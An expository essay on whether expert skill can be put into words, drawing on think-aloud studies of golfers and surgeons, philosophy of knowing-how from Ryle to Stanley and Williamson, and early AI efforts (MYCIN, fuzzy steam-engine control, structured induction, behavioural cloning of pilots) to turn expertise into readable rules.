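In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson criticized how Beilock and Carr had collected the descriptions. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had developed the standard procedure for having people report their thoughts. They held that people can accurately report their thoughts as they have them. Reports become less reliable when people have to explain themselves or remember earlier thoughts.

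Beilock and Carr's golfers had to explain a putt in writing to an imaginary friend. They did this after the putt was over, when they had already made at least 70 putts. They may have filled gaps in their memory with general knowledge of golf, or left things out.

Arsal and colleagues asked 52 golfers to say whatever they were thinking while they putted. The golfers took longer when they spoke, about 22 seconds per putt instead of 18, but they were just as likely to get the ball in the hole. The 26 more skilled golfers expressed 6.0 relevant thoughts per putt on average, compared with 4.1 for the less skilled. The researchers expected the opposite if experts putt automatically.

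The more skilled golfers had about twice as many thoughts about strategy, such as how far the ball had to go or what path it should take. However, both groups expressed fewer than one thought per putt about the mechanics, with no significant difference between them. Arsal and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that skilled golfers think while they putt, but little evidence that they could describe exactly how they move the putter.

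Asking skilled golfers to describe a putt may even make them worse at putting. *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008) found that describing a putt impaired the later performance of higher-skill golfers but not lower-skill golfers.

### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Surgeons teach by explaining what they do, so their omissions matter more than golfers' do. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, recorded three expert surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three surgeons had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible.

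The researchers then interviewed the surgeons about the recordings using cognitive task analysis, a method in which the interviewer goes through the task in detail and keeps asking what the expert does and how they decide. From the interviews, the researchers made a checklist of 26 essential steps and another of important decisions. They then checked the recordings to see how much of each list the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

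| Surgeon | Steps: what to do | Steps: how to do it | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

A second study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), found larger omissions when three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. On average, they left out 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to do an action only 13 per cent of the time. In later interviews, the experts described 44 per cent of the steps without prompting and 66 per cent with prompting.

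These figures show how much experts leave out, but not how much they are unable to say. The lists included only steps that a surgeon had described in an interview, so a step that no surgeon could describe would not count as an omission. The figures therefore cannot settle the philosophical dispute over whether tacit knowledge is impossible to state or merely unstated. Sullivan and colleagues also had no independent list of the correct steps for a colonoscopy, and they relied on one interviewer and three surgeons from the same institution.

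Better descriptions do seem to help students. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and trainee surgeons to either the usual lesson on cricothyrotomy or one that used material from detailed interviews with six surgeons. The group given the interview-based lesson scored 17.75 out of 19 when they performed the operation on a model, compared with 15.14 for the other group.

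The comparison favoured the second group, though, because the examiners' checklist came from the same interviews as the new lesson, and the students had practised with a guide based on it. Some of their improvement may have come from knowing what the examiners would look for. The two groups' scores on a written test of the procedure did not differ significantly.

The interviews also take a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained interviewer needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise. Even then, the description may be incomplete, since the surgeons in the cricothyrotomy study still left out a third of the steps after prompting.

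### Confident but wrong reasons

Besides leaving out steps, people can confidently give wrong reasons for what they do, which psychologists call confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked to explain themselves, they often give whatever reason seems plausible.

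In a well-known experiment, researchers asked shoppers to compare articles of clothing laid out in a row. *The limits of introspection* reports that people chose the item on the far right four times as often as the one on the far left, no matter which item was there. They explained their choices by citing things such as the fabric. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare add that no one mentioned an item's position, and that almost everyone denied being affected by it when asked directly.

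Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that psychologists often cited this work but had not built a research programme on it. They used a method called choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one they rejected. Many people don't notice, and go on to explain why they preferred the option they had rejected. The researchers found very few differences in language between these explanations and ordinary ones, so how an explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true.

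Philosophers still disagree about how much the shopping experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who use it to dismiss introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may be right that she liked the feel of the fabric and still not know that the item's position influenced her. She could hardly have discovered that influence from a single choice, since the researchers had to compare many shoppers to detect the effect.

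The same distinction applies to skilled people. A golfer who says he was thinking about the slope is probably right. But if he says the ball went in because he kept his left elbow still, he is proposing a cause, and he could easily be wrong.

### Which parts of a skill people can report

People can usually say what they are trying to achieve and list the main stages in order. Each surgeon mentioned what to do more often than how to do it, and the more skilled golfers talked readily about where they wanted the ball to go. A typist knows which word he is typing even if he can't say where its letters are on the keyboard.

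Arsal and colleagues cite a possible explanation from the philosophers Wayne Christensen and John Sutton and the psychologist Doris McIlwain, who suggest that skilled people keep conscious control of the parts of a task that vary and need less of it for the parts that stay much the same. A driver has to think about unfamiliar traffic but presses the brake in roughly the same way each time, so he is more likely to remember why he slowed down than how he moved his foot.

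People are much less able to report the cues they respond to, the timing of their movements or the force they use. The surgeons left out most of their decisions, and a student can make little use of a decision without knowing what should prompt it. *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn's review of research on how well people know themselves, includes perception and motor learning among the mental processes that people cannot observe directly. The evidence on timing and force is less direct than the evidence on steps and decisions, because none of the experiments described here compared people's estimates of either timing or force with measurements.

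Brain scans can provide some information about a skill without the person having to describe it. Mason and Just (2020), in *Neural Representations of Procedural Knowledge*, taught people to tie several knots and scanned their brains while they tied the knots or imagined tying them. A computer program could identify the knot from the pattern of brain activity, which is evidence that the brain represents different knots differently. However, the program had learned which patterns went with which knots, so it produced the name of a knot, not instructions for tying it.

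Even careful interviews can leave the most important detail unspecified. Sullivan and colleagues' list of colonoscopy decisions includes "Determine how much you can push without causing harm." The surgeons knew this mattered and could tell a student when to think about it, but the list doesn't specify how much force is safe or describe how too much would feel.

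## Is tacit knowledge impossible to state or only unstated?

The colonoscopy checklist gives no figure for how hard to push. Perhaps no figure would help, because the safe force differs between patients and a surgeon has to feel it. Or perhaps a figure would help but nobody has measured it, in which case a force gauge might be enough to fix the omission. People call the surgeon's knowledge tacit in both cases.

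Philosophers have mostly argued about whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing facts. That question is related to whether anyone could write a skill down, but their arguments do less to settle the second than they seem to.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle was attacking the view that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers a suitable rule or truth. His main argument, applied to chess, runs like this:

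1. Suppose a player can make a clever move only by first considering a maxim, such as "get the king to safety early".
2. People can consider maxims cleverly or stupidly. A weak player may think of the wrong one, or think of the right one too late.
3. So to consider the maxim cleverly, the player must first consider another maxim, about which maxims suit which positions.
4. He can do that cleverly or stupidly too, so he needs yet another maxim, and so on without end.
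5. He would therefore never move. Since people do make clever moves, some clever actions need no rule beforehand.

Ryle compared this to borrowing money, which nobody could do if nobody had any to begin with. He also used a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another statement, "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true", and the pupil accepts that too but still can't see that the conclusion follows. Adding more statements won't help, because drawing a conclusion is something the pupil has to do.

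Critics usually reject the first step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Carl Ginet's example of someone who leaves a room by turning the doorknob. He knows that turning it opens the door, and he acts on this knowledge without saying anything to himself. If people can act on facts in this way, the regress never starts. Jason Stanley added that Ryle may have the same problem, because if using a fact takes extra know-how, using know-how might too.

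Defenders of Ryle reply that appealing to a hidden mental process only shifts the difficulty. Julia Tanney argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* that if such a process applies the right rule at the right moment, the process itself needs explaining.

Computers suggest that only part of Ryle's argument holds. A programmer can store "all humans are mortal" as a statement for the program to look up, or write a procedure that marks every new human in the database as mortal. The blog post *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who wrote in 1975 that the natural way to give a robot knowledge of stacking blocks is to write a program that stacks them. Even a program full of statements needs a procedure for looking them up, and the processor runs that procedure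 without looking anything up. So Ryle was right that a system made only of statements would never do anything, but it doesn't follow that nobody could write down what a working system does.

Ryle also didn't think that knowledge must be impossible to state because experts can't state it. He held that it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he credited Mrs Beeton with extracting the principles of cooking from people who could already cook. He thought the skill came before the stated rules: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." He also wrote that experts "cannot tell us what they know". This is compatible with his view that skill can be explained if someone other than the expert can work out the rules, and if having the rules is not the same as having the skill.

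### Polanyi's bicycle rule

Polanyi went further than Ryle and actually stated a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he explained that a cyclist who begins to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. The bicycle then follows a curve, and the outward push of the curve offsets the pull of gravity. For a given angle of imbalance, the curve must be sharper at lower speeds, in inverse proportion to the square of the speed. In modern notation:

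1/r = g tan θ / v²

Here r is the radius of the curve, θ the angle of lean, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. A cyclist leaning by five degrees at 5 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius falls to about 7 metres.

The rule is true but of no use to someone learning to ride. He can't measure his lean in degrees or judge the radius of his path, and he would fall before he finished the calculation. An engineer could use the rule, because a bicycle robot can have sensors for lean and speed and do the calculation in far less than a thousandth of a second. But the robot would need more than this rule, which describes a steady turn and leaves out how fast to move the handlebars.

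A description that a learner can act on must refer to things they can perceive at the time and movements they can already make, and it must be quick enough to apply. "Keep moving and you won't tip over" does well on all three counts, but it is less accurate than Polanyi's description of cycling, because moving bicycles can tip over. Improving either accuracy or usefulness to the learner may well reduce the other.

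Polanyi called the rules of skill "unspecifiable". *Tacit Knowledge*, a London School of Economics background paper, notes that he could have meant either that the rules work without anyone specifying them (the weak reading) or that nobody could ever specify them (the strong reading). Polanyi's text offers support for both. He wrote that expert judgement survives in science only where nobody has managed to replace it with a measurement, which fits the weak reading. But he also wrote that people can rarely specify important technical processes completely, even after extensive research. The paper suggests he may have kept the strong reading to impress readers and the weak one to retreat to. His bicycle example can't support the strong reading, because he specified the rule himself.

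If nobody has specified an art, Polanyi argued, people can learn it only by watching a master and copying him, including the things the master doesn't know he does. This holds whether the art is impossible to state or only unstated. According to Polanyi, such an art is lost if it goes unused for a generation. Recorded demonstrations weaken this conclusion, because they can preserve a master's movements after his death even if nobody has put them into words.

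### The Dreyfus brothers on expertise

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, denied that experts follow rules at all. Their paper *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992) describes how a chess player improves. A beginner applies rules to features that anyone could pick out, such as who has more pieces. With experience he notices things that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side. Later he sees within seconds that the issue is whether to attack or defend there. Finally, the right move just comes to him. An expert can go back to the rules, but he then plays as haltingly as he did when learning them.

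In Anderson's theory of skill, practice turns slow rules into fast ones. Hubert Dreyfus thought the rules disappear instead. He compared Anderson's view to supposing that a child's training wheels are still on the bicycle but have become invisible, according to a passage that *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) quotes at length.

The brothers concluded that nobody can describe an expert's skill at the level of rules, beliefs or goals. Experience has changed the connections between his neurons, and although early lessons affect how those changes go, nobody could recognise the lessons in the result. They offered three main reasons:

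- Experts act too quickly and easily to be solving problems step by step.
- Attempts to get a theory out of experts, or to build programs on one, had gone badly.
- Artificial neural networks could behave fairly intelligently even though nobody could interpret their calculations as applying a theory.

These reasons count against the idea that experts consciously apply rules, but they are weaker against the idea that experts apply rules unconsciously. Dreyfus and Dreyfus conceded that the rule-based picture was "not provably mistaken". The networks of 1992 were also far below expert level. Networks now beat every human at chess, which strengthens the case that a system can be expert without anyone giving it an expert's rules.

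The argument has another gap, because a system that doesn't follow a rule may still behave as a rule describes. Water settles in a pond without consulting a rule, yet a short rule correctly predicts that its surface will be flat. So even if the brothers are right about what goes on in the expert, a readable description could still fit what he does.

The Dreyfus brothers rejected the idea that expertise could be modeled as a list of situations the expert has met, with the right response to each, because a new situation is never quite the same as an old one. The list would need a measure of which old case is most similar, and a way to combine cases that suggest different moves. Experts can't supply either, since they aren't aware of making any such comparison.

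### Knowing how as a kind of knowing that

Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the opposing view, that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, in 2001, partly with an argument about grammar. They argued that Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper if she knows a fact that answers the question "where could I find one?" Similarly, she knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that she could swim that way.

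This account seems to make know-how much too easy to acquire. Suppose a swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and tells Mary, correctly, "that is a way in which you could swim". Mary believes it and so knows the fact, but she would still sink. Stanley and Williamson answered that she must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which means she must think of that way of swimming as a swimmer does, not as a spectator.

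Many philosophers find this answer obscure or suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it can't solve the problem. In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) thought that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously. The grammatical evidence for the view is also weaker outside English. Russian has a verb for knowing how that never takes a question or a "that" clause, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although defenders of the view reply that a sentence can report knowledge of a fact without having that form.

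Carlotta Pavese clarifies the idea of a practical mode of presentation by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can already carry out and specifies how to combine them. Someone who represents swimming in this way can swim, because he can do every part. This also explains why the same instruction works for one reader and fails for another. "Fold each end into a loop" is a single operation for an adult but many smaller ones for a robot hand, and a toddler may not be able to carry out the operations it requires.

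Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, their view hardly helps a builder who wants a written procedure. Stanley describes a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out his technique and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw," and he counts that as putting the knowledge into words. But "this" refers to the whole technique, so someone who read only a transcript wouldn't learn it. A video of the boxer would teach more, but it would be a demonstration rather than a written procedure.

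### Facts and acuity

Stanley and Krakauer apply the view to movement. They divide motor skill into knowledge of facts, which a person uses to select the right action, and motor acuity, the precision with which the person carries it out. To return a serve, a tennis player needs to know what to do and also hit the ball accurately. Both improve with practice. Stanley and Krakauer accept that acuity may require no knowledge of facts.

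Stanley and Krakauer support their case partly by comparing skill with eyesight. People can get better at judging the angle of a line, but nobody has to teach them to see angles, whereas they have to learn how to return a serve, by instruction or by watching. A skilled person can also fail on purpose. Aristotle observed that medical knowledge can be used to produce disease as well as health, and Ryle's example was a clown who trips deliberately, at the right moment and without hurting himself. Stanley and Krakauer take the ability to fail deliberately as a sign that skilled action is under rational control and draws on knowledge.

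Other researchers disagree about the proposal. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, finds it compelling. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, see an apparent contradiction in it, because the argument for making skill depend on knowledge treats the two as separate. Shmuelof and Krakauer (2014), in *Recent insights into perceptual and motor skill learning*, distinguish between choosing a better action that one can already perform and the slower process of learning to perform a new one.

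The division helps in deciding what a written procedure could contain. In tying a bow, "left loop over right" is a fact, while holding the right tension as the fingers move takes acuity. An author could give the tension in newtons, but reading the number would not make the reader better at holding it. Even factual knowledge can be hard to write down, because, as Stanley and Krakauer say, someone may know a fact and be unable to express it.

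### Explanations that nobody has tried to give

Some sceptics outside academic philosophy think people call knowledge "tacit" too readily. In their view, the label discourages people from looking for an explanation and flatters experts by making their knowledge sound rarer. They point out that even cycling, the standard example, is easier to learn after being told that a moving bicycle tends to stay up. They argue that much of what learners would otherwise discover by falling off is not that hard to put into words.

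The usual reply is that someone learning to ride a bicycle would still have to practise, even after reading the source code of a robot that can ride one. The surgeons' interviews support both sides, because prompting drew out some of the missing steps but not all.

The sociologist Harry Collins offers a way to sort these cases. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divides tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unstated:

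- **Relational** tacit knowledge is unstated for social reasons. People keep trade secrets, or don't realise what a learner is missing. Lifelong tiers of granny bows could have passed on the better crossing if anyone had mentioned it to them.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is held in the body. Balancing a bicycle is Collins's main example, and he argued that the obstacle is human speed. If bicycles fell over slowly enough, as they might where gravity is very weak, a rider could balance by reading Polanyi's rule and following it.
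- **Collective** tacit knowledge is held by a community. Riding in traffic requires a sense of what other road users expect, which differs between cities and changes over time. Collins thought people could acquire it only by taking part in the life of the society concerned.

Much of the disagreement comes from arguing about different kinds of tacit knowledge on this list. The sceptics' best examples are relational, while Polanyi's example of riding a bicycle is somatic. The Dreyfus brothers' examples include hammering in a nail, which is somatic, and holding a conversation, which is largely collective.

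Collins's reasons why some knowledge stays tacit apply differently to machines. A robot with fast sensors could follow rules for balancing a bicycle that a human cyclist is too slow to use. It is less clear how his reasons apply to collective knowledge, such as local driving customs. A driving policy trained to imitate recordings from one city will probably pick up some of these customs without anyone stating them, and it may then apply them in a city where they are wrong.

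### Three meanings of "statable"

When someone says that a skill can or can't be stated, they may mean any of three things.

A skill is statable in principle if a complete and correct description of it exists, however long. Fodor argued that if an organism knows how to do something, there is an answer to the question of how one does it. He thought a machine that perfectly simulated the organism would reveal the answer, since people can translate its program into English. LSE objects that different mechanisms can produce similar results, as in mechanical and quartz watches. This is a good objection when the machine is supposed to explain a person, but it doesn't apply when the question is about the machine itself. A trained policy is a finite list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them, so a complete description of it always exists.

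A skill may have no short description. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions based on twenty yes-or-no facts. There are about a million possible situations, so a table giving the action for each takes about a million bits. In any notation, fewer than one in a thousand of all such policies have a description more than ten bits shorter than the table, because there are far fewer short descriptions than policies. Many policies that work may have much shorter descriptions, since similar situations usually call for similar actions, but nobody can tell without trying how much a given policy's description can be shortened. An author can also shorten a description by accepting some errors.

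A description of a skill is usable if a person can act on it. A simple driving network with a million adjustable numbers needs about a million multiplications for each decision. Someone doing these by hand, at one a second without sleeping, would take more than eleven days to work out a steering movement that the car needs within a tenth of a second.

| Description | Complete and correct? | Brief? | Usable by a person? |
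|---|---|---|---|
| Printout of a network's numbers | Yes | No | No |
| Polanyi's bicycle rule | For steady turns only | Yes | At a desk, but not on a bicycle |
| "Keep moving and you won't tip over" | No | Yes | Yes, with practice |
| "Left loop over right", after crossing right over left | Yes, for that step | Yes | Yes |

Whether a description of a skill is usable depends on what the person wants to do with it. A cyclist needs instructions he can act on quickly enough to keep his balance. An engineer who wants to know whether a driving policy will brake for a cyclist only has to predict what the policy will do, not drive as it does, and she can spend hours working through the description.

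## What happened when AI researchers tried to turn expert skill into rules?

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to describe expert skill in rules that a computer could run and a person could read. At first they asked experts for the rules. Later, some recorded experts at work and had a program look for rules in the recordings. Both approaches produced systems that worked, but that didn't prove the rules described what the experts were doing.

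### Interviews and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules, which its builders usually collect from specialists. Researchers at Stanford University built a well-known one, MYCIN, to help doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection. The University of Calgary's *Knowledge Based Systems* reproduces one of its rules for bacteria in the blood: if the sample came from a normally sterile site and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, there is "suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.7, that they are *Bacteroides*.

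A doctor could check a rule like this without knowing how to program, but collecting a complete and correct set was hard. An interviewer, called a "knowledge engineer", had to question the specialist, turn the answers into rules, test them on cases and return with more questions. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of the early work on expert systems, called this step the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

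Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, thought interviews had a worse problem than slowness. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) described the interviewer's aim as turning "know-how" into "say-how". They argued that experts are confident they can state their rules but are usually wrong, and that the more complex a skill is, the less of it even the expert can access. They gave no measurements, although the later studies of surgeons' omissions fit the claim that experts overestimate their ability to state their rules.

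Experts find it easier to say what is wrong with a particular answer than to state general rules. Stanford researchers used this in TEIRESIAS, a companion program that helped doctors correct MYCIN's rules. In one session, MYCIN had listed *Pseudomonas* as a possible cause of an infection, and the doctor disagreed. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible, which applied only if the broader family of the bacteria was unknown. The doctor said that the rule was correct but that MYCIN should have been able to infer the family. No existing rule could do this in this case, so TEIRESIAS prompted him for a new one.

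This was much like the interviews with surgeons, who remembered more when someone took them through a specific operation. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie mentions a similar case, a loan officer who happily discussed particular clients and what had happened to their loans but was reluctant to generalise.

### Winograd on facts and programs

Researchers also disagreed about how a computer should store knowledge. Terry Winograd set out both sides in a 1975 chapter, *Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy*. Declarativists wanted to store facts separately from a general procedure for reasoning with them, while proceduralists wanted to store knowledge as programs.

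The case for facts is that they are flexible and easy to communicate. A robot that stores "the left loop goes over the right" as a fact can use it to tie a bow, check a bow someone else tied, or answer a question about bows. If the crossing is only a line in a program for tying, the robot can use it only to tie bows.

The case for programs is that much of what people know is how to do something or when a fact is worth using, which is awkward to write as a list of facts. A program can also make one step depend closely on another, as when the fingers begin to shift their grip before the loops have crossed. Winograd saw the dispute as a trade-off between keeping pieces of knowledge independent and letting them interact. He proposed a compromise based on frames, which are descriptions of typical things or situations with procedures attached.

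The philosophical dispute about knowing how involves some of the same questions. The reading list in Rapaport's *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (2001) begins with Ryle, continues with Winograd and ends with Stanley and Williamson.

If-then rules seem to give the benefits of both, since people can read each rule separately and a computer can run it. But rules also interact, so someone who checks them one at a time can approve all of them and still not know what the whole system will do. The doctor using TEIRESIAS, for example, accepted the *Pseudomonas* rule as correct, yet it gave a wrong answer because another rule was missing.

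### A steam engine controlled by verbal rules

One of the clearest successes of asking people for their rules came from an experiment meant to study learning. Assilian's doctoral thesis at Queen Mary College in London, *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, describes a model steam engine connected to a small computer. The computer read the boiler pressure and engine speed and could adjust the heater and the throttle.

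Assilian first built a conventional controller from a mathematical model of the engine, and it worked very well. He then tried controllers that learned from a human operator's example, but they learned unacceptably slowly and never settled on a good strategy. He concluded that the real obstacle was that the operator had no way to talk to the machine.

Researchers then gave the computer rules in words. According to the University of Calgary, these were meant only to give the learning program a better starting point. One rule was, roughly, to lower the heat a lot if the pressure was far too high and not already falling fairly fast.

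A computer can't use "far too high" without a number, and a sharp cut-off would make the engine jerk between settings. Assilian used fuzzy logic, which the engineer Lotfi Zadeh had introduced in 1965. In fuzzy logic a statement can be true to a degree, so a pressure error might count as "big" to a degree of 0.3 and "medium" to a degree of 0.7. A rule with two conditions applies as strongly as the weaker condition, and the program combines the recommendations of all the rules that apply to any degree.

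The verbal rules controlled the engine about as well as the conventional controller did. *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (Mamdani and Assilian, 1999, a reissue of a 1975 paper) called the result "far better than expected". The learning program was no longer needed, and when it started from the verbal rules, it learned only less effective strategies.

There are several likely reasons why a few rough rules were enough:

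- The operator's words referred to things that instruments already measured. Nobody had to explain how to recognise high pressure by sight or touch.
- The controller took new readings all the time. If it cut the heat slightly too much, the pressure fell below its target and another rule corrected this. Someone who pulls a shoelace loop all the way through the knot has to start again.
- People adjusted the rules. Assilian modified both the heater rules and the throttle rules after trying them, and he had got to know the engine thoroughly while testing it.

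The third reason makes it harder to tell whose knowledge the controller contained. Assilian judged the rules by how well the engine ran and changed them to make it run better. The rules' success is good evidence that they were useful but weak evidence that they matched what the operator did.

Factories already had rules of this kind. A training manual told lime-kiln operators to add fuel if the burning zone was slightly too cool, but to reduce fuel and slow the kiln if the zone was drastically too cool. A newcomer would probably not guess the second rule, yet experienced operators could state it in a few words. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990) lists cement-kiln control, in 1977, among the applications of fuzzy logic that followed. *From Electrical Engineering and Computer Science to Fuzzy Languages* (Seising, 2011) credits the steam engine with starting a boom in fuzzy control,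 first in Japan and then elsewhere. Zadeh had expected his theory to appeal mainly to social scientists.

### Rules from examples

Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky built two versions of a system for diagnosing plant diseases, one using rules stated by an expert and the other using rules that a program induced from examples. The induced rules gave better diagnoses, and the expert agreed that they were better than his own, though they had not seemed obvious to him at first.

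Programs of this kind often produce a decision tree, a set of questions that leads to an answer. The program looks for the question that best separates the examples according to their answers, splits them into groups and repeats the process within each group. The twenty recorded moments of driving on a straight road would need only one question, which is whether the car is left of centre, centred or right of centre. Ross Quinlan wrote two influential programs for building such trees, ID3 and its successor C4.5.

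Michie and Hayes-Michie saw this as a way to avoid interviewing experts. A master teaches an apprentice mostly through well-chosen examples, so they proposed to teach the computer the same way. Unlike the apprentice, the computer would end up with rules that people could read.

### The superarticulate machine

Michie hoped that such a machine could explain a skill better than the people who had it. Michie (1986) named this idea in *Technology Lecture. The Superarticulacy Phenomenon in the Context of Software Manufacture*. His main example was a chess program that Alen Shapiro built with help from Danny Kopec, an International Master.

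The program dealt with chess endings where White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. There are 209,718 such positions with White to move, and the task was to decide which ones White can win. An ordinary decision tree could do this with 83 nodes, but Michie called it a theory "for Martians" because a person reading it would learn nothing about chess.

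Shapiro then divided the problem into smaller ones, a method he called structured induction. It worked like this:

1. The expert looks at a position and says what he would need to know about it to decide whether White wins.
2. He does the same for more positions until he has no new properties to add.
3. At this point he can't say exactly how he combines the properties, so a program works out the combination from examples.
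4. If a property is itself complicated, such as whether Black can delay the pawn, the expert and the program go through the same steps for that property.

The result had four levels. It used 36 basic properties and eight intermediate concepts that the chess master had named. At the top level, White wins if he can safely capture the rook. If he can't, he wins only if all of these conditions hold:

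- Black has no simple way to delay the pawn.
- No black piece controls the square where the pawn would become a queen.
- White's king is not in stalemate.
- Black has no good threat of a delayed skewer, which is an attack through one piece to another behind it.

Michie writes in *Discovery as Collaboration* that grandmasters can classify these positions with nearly perfect accuracy but can't fully justify their answers. The program could do both, and specialists who questioned it felt that it understood the endgame better than they did.

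These were Michie's accounts of work at his own institute, but the example does show that a readable theory of a skill can exist even if no expert can state it. However, a superarticulate machine may explain clearly how to do something without explaining how the expert does it. The program had to give the right answer for each position, but nobody tested whether it reached that answer the way Kopec did.

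Structured induction also needed a lot of the expert's time. Michie had worked for a company that sold such systems, whose contracts specified how many hours per month the client's specialist would provide. He compared getting specialists to take part to making water flow uphill. Businesses still found the method worthwhile. Michie reported that Westinghouse, an American engineering company, used it to improve a nuclear fuel refining plant and saved more than 10 million dollars a year. But the bottleneck remained, because someone still had to get the useful concepts out of the specialist.

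### "Learning to Fly"

A chess master can stop and discuss a position, but a pilot who stops to explain a landing may crash. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Claude Sammut, Scott Hurst, Dana Kedzier and Michie tried to get rules for piloting from recordings alone. This was behavioural cloning with decision trees instead of neural networks. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe how it worked:

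1. **Recording.** Three people each flew the same route 30 times in a flight simulator. Whenever they changed a control, the simulator saved the new setting and the state of the aircraft, including its speed, height and angle. With up to 1,000 control actions in a flight, this gave about 90,000 events.
2. **Allowing for reaction time.** Pilots respond to what they saw a moment ago, and sometimes to what they expect to see next. The researchers paired each action with the state a short time before it. They had to estimate the delay, because nobody could tell what the pilot had been responding to.
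3. **Dividing the flight.** The researchers split each flight into seven stages: take-off, level flight, a right turn, a left turn back, lining up with the runway, descent and landing.
4. **Separating the pilots.** They made a different autopilot for each person, because people flew in different ways. To hold a steady height, for example, a pilot can adjust the throttle or keep moving the nose up and down.
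5. **Building the trees.** For each stage, C4.5 built four decision trees, one each for the elevator, the rollers, the thrust and the flaps. The elevator tilts the nose and the rollers bank the aircraft. Each autopilot therefore had 28 trees.
6. **Pruning.** The researchers removed more and more branches from each tree and tried the result in the simulator. They stopped when the tree could no longer control the aircraft, and so found the smallest version that still worked.

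The trees became if-statements in the simulator's code. One pilot's elevator rule for take-off was very short:

```
if elevation > 4:         level pitch
else if airspeed <= 0:    level pitch
else:                     pitch up 5
```

Elevation here is the angle of the nose above the horizon, and "pitch up 5" is a strong pull on the stick. Following the rule means pulling back once the aircraft is moving, until elevation reaches 4, and then leveling the stick.

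The rule is easy to understand, but the elevation of 4 in it makes sense only together with a delay that the rule doesn't mention. The autopilot reproduces the human delay, so the nose keeps rising after it passes 4 and usually reaches about 11, close to the angle the pilot usually reached. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the pilot was aiming for 4.

The most readable rules may also differ from the ones that flew the aircraft. The rules for the left turn were complicated, so Bain and Sammut print deliberately over-pruned versions. In these, the rollers bank the aircraft to the left and the elevator pulls the nose up more as the bank gets steeper. The two rules produce a coordinated turn even though neither refers to the other control. They help explain turning, but the full trees may not always do the same thing.

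### Cause and effect in a readable rule

A readable rule can also reverse cause and effect. Suppose C4.5 produced a rule that made high airspeed a reason for full thrust. An aircraft flies fast because the pilot has opened the throttle.

This mistake is easy to explain. A pilot opens the throttle fully at the start of the runway and keeps it open as the aircraft speeds up, so most of the recorded moments with high airspeed also have full thrust. High airspeed therefore predicts the throttle setting well, and C4.5 selects good predictors. It has no information about which came first or which caused the other.

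Anyone who followed such a rule literally would never take off. The airspeed is zero at the start of the runway, so they would not open the throttle, and without thrust the airspeed would stay at zero. Yet the rule could match the pilot's actions at nearly every recorded moment, because the pilot first opens the throttle only once per take-off.

Heavier pruning might remove such a rule, but only by luck. Pruning removes branches that do little to improve predictions, whether or not those branches reverse cause and effect. It could just as easily remove a correct branch that applies only to a few moments, such as the one for starting the take-off.

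The rule's readability would help here, because anyone who knows how aircraft work could see that it was absurd. In a field that nobody understands well, an equally bad rule might look like a discovery. A rule can therefore be short and clear, match the recordings closely and still describe the skill incorrectly. Neural policies can make the same kind of mistake, called causal confusion, but there is no rule for people to inspect.

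### The clean-up effect

The autopilots often flew more smoothly than the people they had copied. Michie and Roger Chambers had noticed something similar in 1969, when they worked on a task in which a person balanced a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Their program, BOXES, divided the possible situations into boxes, recorded what the person did in each, and then always chose the person's most frequent action. Chambers and Michie expected the program to do better than its teacher because the person's occasional errors would be "averaged out". Researchers later called this the clean-up effect.

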